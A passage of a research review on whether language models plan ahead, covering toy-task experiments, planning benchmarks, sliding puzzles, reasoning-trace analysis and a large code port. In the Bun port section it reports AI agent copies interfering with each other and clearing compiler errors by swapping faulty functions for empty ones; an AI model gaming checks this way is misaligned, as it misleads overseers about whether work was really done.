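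To tell these apart, they trained some models without the $j > i$ terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training doesn't reward it for storing information there for later use. If it does about as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

They first built a task where breadcrumbs should not be enough. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and usually just has to return it. Occasionally, with probability $p$, it must return a sum over the previous ten numbers instead:

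$$\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \sin(10x_{n-2}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10})$$

A small network has difficulty computing ten sines at once. It can much more easily compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, where the value doesn't help with the current answer, and add up the stored values when a later answer requires their sum. Two-layer transformers learned to do this with ordinary training. Probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second. With $p = 0.3$, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model still did far better than the myopic one at $p = 0.01$, when a stored sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed.

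On real text the difference was small. These are the losses for models of GPT-2's smallest size, with 124 million parameters:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions improves the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps 1.93 of that, or 94%. Breadcrumbs therefore seem to account for most of this improvement at this size. Preparing for later tokens also barely worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions. When Wu and colleagues gave a new model the ordinary model's earlier hidden states and optimized it for the next token alone, the loss fell only to 3.26.

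They then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they judged it no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. But they started from weights that already had ordinary training, so the gap partly measures how much worse a model gets when further training stops rewarding something it had already learned to do. The passages were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room to prepare for distant tokens. The trend suggests that today's much larger models do more pre-caching, but it doesn't show how much more.

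The stored sine helps with a later answer but doesn't affect the present one, so pre-caching isn't yet look-ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found something closer to it by measuring how much information small models' hidden states contained about future tokens. This information faded steadily with distance in models that wrote sentences from an artificial grammar, but stayed comparatively high in models that had to find long paths through a graph, even with plain next-token training. How much the hidden states contain about distant tokens therefore seems to depend a good deal on the task.

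### A star with five arms

The best-known argument that next-token training can fail to teach look-ahead also uses path-finding. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task to make this argument in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). Suppose the centre is point 7 and the five arms are as follows.

| Arm | Route outwards from the centre |
|---|---|
| A | 7 → 12 → 45 → 3 → 88 |
| B | 7 → 31 → 60 → 19 → 52 |
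| C | 7 → 90 → 14 → 66 → 27 |
| D | 7 → 5 → 71 → 38 → 40 |
| E | 7 → 83 → 22 → 9 → 56 |

The model gets the twenty links in random order instead of this table, along with the start (7) and a goal, say 27. It must write the whole route: 7, 90, 14, 66, 27. An easy method is to begin at 27 and trace the links back to the centre.

During training, the model predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens in its input, which is called teacher forcing. When it has to predict 14, the input already contains 90, so it can find the link that starts with 90 and copy the other end. It can predict 66 and then 27 the same way, and none of these steps requires the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

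The trick doesn't work for the first step, because five links start at 7. A model that guesses the first step and copies the rest perfectly gets an average of 80% of the four tokens right in training, but on its own it finds the correct route only one time in five. If it guesses 31, it will copy the rest of arm B and finish at 52.

The remaining error on the first step does not easily teach the model the backward method, because the method only helps when it is complete. The model has to go from 27 to 66, from 66 to 14 and from 14 to 90, and if any one of these lookups is wrong, it ends up at an unrelated point and does no better than a guess. Getting two out of three right gives training nothing to build on. With ten candidate operations for each lookup, three lookups would give 1,000 combinations and ten lookups ten billion. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a version of this under simplifying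 assumptions. The later tokens in the answer could have guided the model through the intermediate results, but the model already predicts them by copying.

The experiments fit this explanation well. A small transformer, GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, learned 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they got the first step right about as often as guessing would, which is 20% of the time with five arms. When the experimenters supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out that the failure occurs even with two arms.

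Two changes helped:

- **Reversing the answer.** The model writes 27, 66, 14, 90, 7. Only one link leads into each point, so every step is a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task.
- **Hiding the correct answer during training.** Dummy tokens replace the earlier part of the answer in the input, so there is nothing to copy from. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where GPT-2 Large learned the last points on the route first and the first point last. On most graphs the models could not even fit the training examples.

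Reversal proves that the task itself is easy, but it moves the planning into the written answer. Hiding the answer is the more interesting fix because the model must then do the tracing internally. This works only some of the time, which is a reason to doubt that copying explains every failure.

Xu and colleagues showed the same problem more clearly by training a small transformer on star graphs to predict only the first step, which left no later tokens to copy. It learned graphs with arms of length three, so next-token training does not fail completely, but it could not learn arms of length four. In both experiments, the model gets no help learning the intermediate lookups, because in the earlier one it can predict the later tokens by copying, and in this one the training data doesn't contain them.

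Another of their results also suggests that finding the method is harder than carrying it out. Language models trained on arms of length six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but models trained on arms of length five learned a method that still worked, though less reliably, on arms up to length eight. When these models went wrong, they often named a point further out on the correct arm, as if they had traced back from the goal but stopped too early. Once the small transformer had learned to solve stars with three or more arms, its attention was concentrated on the links of the correct arm, which also suggests tracing back. This is look-ahead by deduction from the goal, and there is no sign that the model assesses the other arms.

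### Learning to search a graph

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had more success by mixing easy and hard problems. They gave a six-layer transformer a graph, a start and a goal, and asked for the next point on a route between them. The graph's links were one-way and formed no loops. The researchers measured difficulty by how many steps the model must look ahead to rule out the wrong branches.

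The choice of training graphs made a large difference. Most random graphs need only one or two steps of look-ahead, and a model trained on 883 million of them did badly even on graphs that needed five. Another model was trained on graphs that covered every amount of look-ahead from 1 to 20 steps and were built so that shortcuts don't help. It was almost perfect on every kind of graph tested. When the training graphs needed at most 12 steps, the model could handle 13 and 14 but no more. A model trained on a mixture of look-aheads can learn the short cases first and then extend the method to longer ones, which it can't do if all its training graphs need the same number of steps.

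To find out how the model did it, they changed individual attention weights and noted which changes reduced the score of the model's answer. They then used activation patching to work out what information each important weight carried. The result was a method close to the doubling in the theory. For every point in the graph, the model keeps a set of other points that it can reach, and each layer merges these sets. On a chain of points numbered 1 to 9, it goes roughly like this:

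| Stage | What the state for point 1 records |
|---|---|
| links read | 2 is reachable |
| one merge | 3 is reachable, since 2 leads to 3 |
| two merges | 5 is reachable, since 3 leads to 5 |
| three merges | 9 is reachable, since 5 leads to 9 |

The states for other points go through the same process at the same time, including points on branches that don't lead to the goal. This small network therefore comes much closer to search than the star-tracing models do. It represents routes several steps long that it will not take, and the goal determines which route it follows. But it compares routes only by whether they reach the goal. It does not need to pass back the values of different outcomes, and it does not control what it examines, because it examines everything every time.

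The model also learned the method less often as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't fix this. Letting it write out its search step by step made the task easier and removed the need for more layers, but it still struggled on larger graphs. Ma and Sojoudi do prove that training can teach a two-layer transformer to write out a depth-first search, but their proof assumes carefully chosen training data and a network whose width grows with the graph. Saparov and colleagues gave their model an advantage that language models lack, by letting every position read every other, including later ones.

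### Looking ahead before committing to a token

If ordinary training rarely teaches look-ahead, another option is to train for it directly. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, do this with a method called latent lookahead. At a chosen point, usually just after the question, the model holds back its next token. It feeds its last hidden state back in as though it were a token, takes the new hidden state that results, and repeats this $\tau$ times. Training pushes these $\tau$ states to predict the next $\tau$ tokens of the correct answer. They can all read one another, so a guess about a later token can change the guess about the first one. Only then does the model write that first token. A hidden state carries far more than a token's 17 bits, and feeding it back avoids an early commitment to one word. (Looped and continuous-thought models also reuse hidden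 states, without this particular kind of training.)

A small Sudoku shows the intended benefit. Suppose the first empty cell could be 1 or 3, and a later cell in the same row, column or box can only be 3. The first cell then has to be 1, but the model can infer this only by taking the later cell into account before filling in the first.

The main tests used a two-layer transformer. The baselines included ordinary training and training with "pause" tokens, which give the model the same number of extra positions to compute in but don't train it to predict several tokens ahead.

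| Task | Ordinary | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (which of two points can be reached) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The maze result is weak, because the gain over ordinary training is only six of the 200 test mazes. The Sudoku gains are stronger evidence. More layers don't account for them, since an ordinary 32-layer transformer scored only 80% on the small Sudoku. Extra computation explains part of the improvement. When Noci and colleagues kept the repeated passes but trained only the last of the $\tau$ states, the model still beat ordinary training, though by less than the full method did.

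The paper describes the model as exploring several continuations, but the evidence for that is weaker. Over successive steps, the first state's prediction moved from a mixture of digits towards a single digit. Gradual refinement would produce the same pattern, and a state that gives some probability to 1 and some to 3 need not contain two simulated ways of finishing the puzzle. The method also did not carry over easily to existing language models. In Olmo 2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion, results on mathematics and logic were mixed and, overall, about the same as with ordinary training.

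### From toy tasks to large models

A single success in a toy model can show that something is possible. The graph-search transformer refutes the claim that training on a single next token can never produce a search through alternatives. A toy model's failure is much weaker evidence of impossibility, because it may be specific to one training recipe. The path-star task looked impossible until Xu and colleagues tried shorter arms, and training on a mixture of difficulties took a six-layer network well past the arms of length five that GPT-4o learned.

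Ordinary text might provide such a mixture, since it contains both easy and hard problems, often with the working written out. The birth-year test suggests that it doesn't provide enough, at least for models of 8 billion parameters, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pre-training. The same study gives some reason to take small experiments seriously, because results on synthetic tasks with models under 100 million parameters had correctly predicted which architectures would do better at 8 billion.

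Planning problems written in words gave similar results to the toy problems. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, fine-tuned a language model on finished plans of 3 to 16 actions and tested it on problems that needed 17 to 32. Imitating the plans did not give the model a robust ability to plan. When it wrote out intermediate reasoning, more of its plans were executable, meaning that every action was legal, but no more of them reached the goal. Reinforcement learning helped most, but it raised the share of valid plans on the longer problems by only 7%.

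Leading models have since written far longer valid plans, but this doesn't contradict the measurements on stars. GPT-5.4's limit of seven steps was measured when it had to name the first point with its reasoning turned off, and models that can write before they answer can still produce very long plans.

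## Tests of the plans that models write

The most direct test of planning is to give a model a task and run a validator on the plan it writes. This works even for commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect, so much of the evidence about the strongest models comes from such tests.

### The case that language models cannot plan

For several years the results were poor. The main test set of the standard benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 tasks of this size. It solved 206 after seeing one worked example, and 214 when the example also listed the blocks' positions after every step. GPT-3, an older model, solved only 122 even after fine-tuning on 1,000 solved tasks. Human volunteers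 did much better than either model.

Valmeekam and colleagues then renamed the actions and objects in the tasks but kept the rules the same. The new names would not affect a classical planner, which only manipulates symbols, but GPT-4's score fell to 26 out of 600 with misleading names and to 12 with random ones.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) draw on results like these in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* to argue that language models do approximate retrieval, which means producing something close to plans in their training data. They split planning into knowing what actions exist and combining them so that they don't interfere with one another. Models are good at the first part, but the second is harder. Suppose the goal is to have a red block on a blue one and the blue one on a green one. Putting red on blue first looks like progress, but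 the blue block then can't move until the red one comes off. A model's plan for a wedding can leave conflicts like this unresolved because nobody runs it through a validator.

They also argued that models can't repair their plans by checking them. On a problem similar to map colouring, GPT-4 was no better at verifying solutions than at finding them. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected correct ones. They concluded that models should suggest plans for external verifiers to check.

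A few months later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write long reasoning traces. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) gives its scores on the same kind of tasks:

| Blocksworld tasks solved | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one worked example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1 | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

o1 solved 37% of the tasks with random names, which retrieval of familiar plans can't easily explain, although o1 clearly depended on the names a good deal. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) kept the negative verdict for ordinary language models and treated reasoning models like o1 as a separate question. It also compared the models with Fast Downward, a classical planner, which solved all 600 tasks with misleading names in about a quarter of a second each. An o1 model given one example solved 247 of them and took 82 seconds on average.

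A model that simulates every step of a plan may still make more mistakes when meaningless labels replace familiar names, because it has to keep the labels apart as it works. A drop in accuracy on disguised problems is therefore not conclusive evidence that the model relies on recognising names. A small drop is easier to interpret, because a model that did rely on familiar names would fail without them.

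### Tasks from a planning competition

PlanBench has since become easy for some models. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four of the benchmark's task sets, two of them disguised, without a planner. GPT-5.4 still did much worse without a planner than with one.

Corrêa and colleagues used far bigger tasks. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and 470 passengers in the elevator domain. The models received each task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, along with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's satisficing planning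 track.

This is how many of the 45 tasks in each domain they solved. In the "random" columns, random strings replace every name.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
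| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto goals) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **All 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

This ability is recent. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random names.

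Gemini's overall lead over the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, comes from two domains. It solved 36 more tasks than the planner in Childsnack and Spanner, but 25 fewer in the other six domains combined. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as it does in those two. A short procedure, learned in training or worked out from the task description, may be enough there. Both models fell well behind the planner in Sokoban, where the player can push a box but never pull it back, so a careless early move can make the task unsolvable. Floortile is an exception to this pattern, because it restricts where the robots can move and Gemini still came out ahead. Gaps of a few tasks mean little, since each task was attempted only once. Gemini even solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones.

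With random names, Gemini solved 231 tasks instead of 245, a drop of about 6%. GPT-5's score fell by 26% and that of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, by 41%. Recognising known domains may have helped Gemini, but it can't account for most of its result. In its reasoning traces, Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules, but never the other four domains. If its score with random names depended on recognition, it should have fallen much more in the domains it didn't recognise. It fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

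GPT-5 may not have needed much foresight to write its 1,729-step elevator plan. A simple rule is to serve passengers one at a time by going to the passenger's floor, letting them in, going to their destination and letting them out. This takes at most four actions per passenger, or up to 1,880 for the 470 passengers in one of the largest tasks, so the rule would produce a plan of about the same length. The elevator domain was also the easiest for the classical planners, which solved all 45 tasks, while GPT-5 failed to solve ten.

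The number of solved tasks also doesn't reflect the computing resources, energy and time used. The classical planners usually need seconds on a single processor core. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run, and the language models in general use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners.

### Sliding tiles and straight corridors

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. Finding a shortest plan is harder because the planner must also show that no shorter plan works. Sliding puzzles show some of this difference, because their solutions take few moves but must be worked out carefully.

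The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. It has 181,440 solvable arrangements, and none needs more than 31 moves, but putting one tile in place often moves another out of place. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 of these puzzles to four models. The models had no tools, and their solutions could be any length. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% with a plain prompt and 30% after seeing examples worked through with a simple search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model than the one that did best on the competition tasks, solved one puzzle.

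Most failures were illegal moves, which means the models had lost track of the board. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose considerably, to 68%, when it was allowed up to three more attempts, each resuming from the last valid board, with a prompt that gave details of the error and the length of the shortest solution. Its successful solutions averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough, and took about 24 minutes each.

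Schepanowski and Ling then used a program to track the board so that the models didn't have to. It gave the model the current position and a list of legal moves, and the model chose one move at a time. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking eventually returned to an earlier position in every trial, and GPT-5-mini made an average of 47 legal moves to get about six moves closer to the goal.

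They interpret this as weak planning, but the set-up also made planning unusually hard. Each request included only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. A model that had worked out a 30-move route would have to work it out again at the next request, and if it found a different route, it might undo its progress. (The searchless chess network had a similar problem when it switched between winning lines.) The result shows that the models weren't reliably finding *short* routes, because a solver that always found the shortest one would get one move closer at every request. It is weaker evidence about whether they could find and follow a complete route in a single response.

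The best models have since become much more accurate. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) compares seven recent models on boards with varying numbers of blocks. The models had to give the shortest complete plan, again without tools or feedback. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on both measures of correctness over 960 outputs each, but their plans were longer than the shortest possible by an average of 8.3, 9.7 and 13.0 moves respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly older model, averaged 28.4 extra moves and also made more mistakes. The boards differ from those in the 8-puzzle study, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but tracking the board no longer seems to be the main obstacle for the strongest models.

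A general-purpose recipe would produce extra moves, and so would a search that stopped at the first solution it found.

Another test, *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), required no search. It reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only correct plan is to move in the same direction the right number of times. GPT-5 and two other reasoning models still got steadily worse once the plan took more than about 25 moves.

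Monti and colleagues suggest that the models miscount the squares. If a model has a probability $p$ of slipping at each square, its chance of getting a corridor of length $\ell$ right is roughly $(1-p)^\ell$. With $p = 0.02$, that is 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. When they let models pass the problem to a classical planner, results improved only modestly. The planner does all the searching in that arrangement, so the remaining errors probably arise largely when the model reads and describes the map. This may be why GPT-5 can write a valid plan of 1,729 steps and still fail in a corridor, because the competition tasks list the facts by name, while a corridor is a row of nearly identical characters.

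### Judging what can and cannot happen

A score for finished plans combines several skills, which the ACPBench-Hard benchmark is designed to test separately. It has 130 questions of each of eight kinds. Some are about a single step, such as which actions are legal now or what will be true after a given action. Others are about everything that might happen later. Reachability questions ask whether some state or action can ever come about. Landmark questions ask which facts must hold at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. For example, if only a truck can carry a package to London, "the package is in the truck" is a landmark.

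Huang and colleagues, who used this benchmark, wanted to know whether one general planning ability lay behind all eight kinds of question. They borrowed a statistical method from educational testing, called item response theory. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly is

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

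A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If this were the whole story, a better model should improve on every kind of question. Huang and colleagues compared it with versions that have two or more abilities, and the best balance between accuracy and simplicity came from

$$P = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Because the two chances are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on one part and 20% on the other gets the question right 19% of the time. A version that added the two abilities instead predicted unseen answers barely better than a version with a single ability.

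The method finds the two abilities without labels, so Huang and colleagues named each one based on the questions that mostly needed it. Checking plans and predicting the next state mostly needed what they call operational reasoning, while reachability and landmarks mostly needed structural enumeration. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and with written reasoning, but structural enumeration barely changed. Letting the models record visited states and dead ends in files didn't help much either. For seven of the eight models that could use the files, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary written reasoning.

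Failure to list the reachable states explains only some of Qwen3.5-27B's errors. When the researchers gave the model a complete, correct list, its score on state reachability rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. The supplied list did not improve accuracy on landmarks, which went from 53.8% to 52.3%, and the model still scored only 10% on questions about reachable actions.

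Scores also depend on the form of the question. On questions about reachable actions, models that wrote out their reasoning averaged about 3% when they had to produce the answer themselves and 63% when they answered yes or no. Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the models weren't good in either form, but the free-form score makes them look even worse.

A model can be weak at these questions and still write valid plans, because a plan needs only one route that works. To show that a state is unreachable, a solver has to rule out every route, either by examining them all or by finding an argument that covers them all. The parity rule, which shows that half of the 8-puzzle's arrangements are unsolvable, is one such argument. Structural enumeration is therefore closer to search than operational reasoning is, so it is interesting that performance on it did not improve with scale. But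 Huang and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized open models, leaving out GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 among others, so the result may not hold for the models that did well on the competition tasks.

### A long job with a supervisor

Models now also do jobs far longer than any of these puzzles. In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how 535,496 lines of Zig became a Rust version that passed all of Bun's tests 11 days later. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. (Bun belongs to Anthropic, and Sumner works there.)

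A job like this needs planning, but it is hard to say how much of the planning the model did. Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the structure of the old program, so the work was already divided into 1,448 files. Sumner then spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the process on three files before starting on the rest.

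Up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The copies worked through roughly 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler, then turned to the test suite, which makes over a million checks.

Early on, some copies ran commands that interfered with the others' work. Later, copies removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Each time, Sumner noticed and had Claude change the instructions. The finished version had 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

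Besides filling in lines, Claude wrote and revised the procedures that the copies followed. But it shared the work of a meta-loop (choosing what to work on, judging the results and deciding when to stop) with Sumner, the compiler and the tests. We can't tell from one successful port what each contributed. We would need comparisons, such as repeating the job with a weaker model under the same supervision, or with Claude but without the reviewers or without Sumner.

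### From a valid plan to the way it was made

Corrêa and colleagues write that the question "can LLMs plan?" is settling. That seems right if the question is whether models can produce valid plans for tasks they haven't seen. A model couldn't produce a correct plan for hundreds of blocks by chance, and it couldn't have memorised the plan because the tasks were new. So the models are competent at this, and the claim that they only retrieve familiar plans now looks wrong for the best of them.

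A validator accepts any valid plan, however the model produced it, so passing these tests doesn't show how a model plans. Harder tasks give a little more evidence. Success in Sokoban, where a push that looks useful may be impossible to undo, is better evidence of look-ahead than success in an elevator task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 Sokoban tasks when the names in them were randomized. But a learned policy like the searchless chess network's could also produce a valid Sokoban plan, and only the reasoning trace or the hidden states could show whether the model looked ahead.

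## Whether written reasoning about alternatives decides the choice

A model can search within its reasoning trace by naming a move, imagining the reply, judging the resulting position, then going back to try another move. Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, is a simple example. Given 2, 5 and 9 and a target of 13, a model might write that 9 + 5 = 14, that 14 − 2 = 12 is too low and 14 + 2 = 16 too high, then return to the start and find that 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 − 5 = 13. This text describes a tree in which two branches leave the start and the first splits in two.

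In Countdown, arithmetic determines which branch succeeds. Most moves in a board game neither win nor lose immediately, so a player has to compare them. A model could write out such a comparison and still choose its move for other reasons.

### Learning to search in writing

Training text rarely includes the false starts that came before a solution. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a transformer from scratch on transcripts of simple search programs playing Countdown, including their dead ends and backtracking. Its search accuracy was 25% higher than that of models trained only on the best route to each solution.

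Reinforcement learning on final answers can encourage the same habits without transcripts, because a model that notices a mistake and goes back is more likely to get the answer right. But the starting model matters a lot. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown this way and found that they improved very differently. The paper links the difference to habits such as checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target.

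Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how rewarding outcomes changes written search in chess. They trained small models on human games, then on reasoning traces made up entirely of chess moves, with one line of play after another, and finally rewarded the models for solving whole puzzles. In the two runs whose traces they analysed, the written search trees became wider during this last stage, but their maximum depth hardly changed. The models more often included the correct move among their candidates, and more often chose the best candidate they had considered. The models still struggled with solutions longer than five moves.

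Another problem with written search is that when a model writes "let me try something else", it usually doesn't specify which earlier position it is returning to. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to write searches for Blocksworld, grid navigation and Sokoban. Although the model could read its whole search history, it did not reliably beat a conventional search program guided by the same kind of model that saw only one position at a time. When each written step also named the position it continued from, the model solved more tasks and examined fewer positions.

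### A tournament of four-in-a-row

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the alternatives they write about. They used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is less common online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorised good moves.

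The tournament had 27 entrants, a few of which were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen entrants returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis used the 9,696 full traces from the other 14.

GPT-5 then turned each trace into a tree. The first level held the moves considered in the trace, the next held the replies to those moves, and so on. To check this step, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched exactly in 75% of them and usually differed by a single move in the rest. Its maximum depth was correct in 98.6% of the 140 traces. Transcription errors therefore probably don't explain the results.

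The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead in the same game. Models that wrote larger trees won more often, and GPT-OSS-120B won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. When Chen and colleagues included both breadth and depth in one regression, breadth predicted the win rate and depth did not. However, the regression had only 14 data points, which is few for separating the effects of two quantities that tend to rise together.

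### Four ways to get from a tree to a move

Even a shallow tree can decide a move, so Chen and colleagues compared four rules for predicting a move from a tree to find out how the models used their trees. All four rules score a board with the same kind of formula, which counts patterns such as two or three pieces in an open line and rewards pieces near the centre. The researchers fitted the formula's weights to each model's moves.

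- **No tree.** Score the board after every legal move, including moves that the trace doesn't mention.
- **Myopic.** Score the board after each candidate move in the trace and ignore everything that follows.
- **Full tree.** Score the end of each written line, then back up the values, assuming that the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player.
- **Discount.** Mix a position's own score $h(s)$ with the value backed up from later positions. When the opponent is about to reply, this gives

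$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

The discount rule is the same as the myopic rule when $\gamma = 0$ and the same as the full-tree rule when $\gamma = 1$.

Suppose a trace considers two moves and two replies to each, and the formula gives these scores:

| Candidate | Right after the move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
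| A | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The myopic rule favours A. The full-tree rule favours B, because a good opponent would answer A with reply 1. Under the discount rule, A is worth $6 - 5\gamma$ and B is worth $4 - \gamma$, so the rule favours B when $\gamma$ is above ½. If a third move scored 7 but the trace never mentioned it, only the no-tree rule would favour it.

A softmax converts each rule's values into probabilities. Here the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88% and the full-tree rule gives it 12%. If the model plays A, that is evidence for the myopic rule, and adding up such evidence over many turns shows which rule fits better.

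The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable data. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule alone 512 times. The best value of $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. With a more general scoring formula, the best value was zero for ten models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three, so a few models may have given later positions some weight.

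The fit is weaker evidence against the idea that written search decides the choice than it appears, because the trees contain the model's moves but not its comments on them. If a model writes that a line wins by force, the full-tree rule leaves out that judgement and scores the line's final position with the researchers' formula.

The full-tree rule also treats candidates unevenly when the trace examines some more closely than others. In the example, if the trace had listed no replies to B, B would keep its score of 4, while A would still fall to 1. A sensible player would know that the opponent has awkward replies to B too. A model that examines its favourite move closely and then plays it can therefore look myopic under this rule.

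Some look-ahead is hard to tell apart from pattern recognition. An opponent with three in a row and an open fourth square can win next turn. A player can see this threat by imagining the winning move or by recognizing the pattern, which the myopic rule's formula counts. The models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more often.

### Deleting parts of a trace

Chen and colleagues also changed the traces directly, using three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph by its role, the candidate move it belonged to and the future moves it mentioned. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the edited trace back to the model that wrote it and had that model choose a move again.

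| Edit | Moves that changed, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Delete the final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Delete the final decision and the largest rejected branch | 0.0–1.2% |
| Delete the final decision and the chosen move's branch | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, then restore paragraphs that mention only first moves | 2.5–4.5% |
| Restore paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies as well | 2.1–3.7% |

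Deleting the chosen branch from the trace changed between a third and three-fifths of the choices, so the trace clearly influences the move. Restoring the text about first moves undid nearly all of these changes. Adding the replies as well lowered the rate of changed choices by at most another 2.1 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each move drives the choice.

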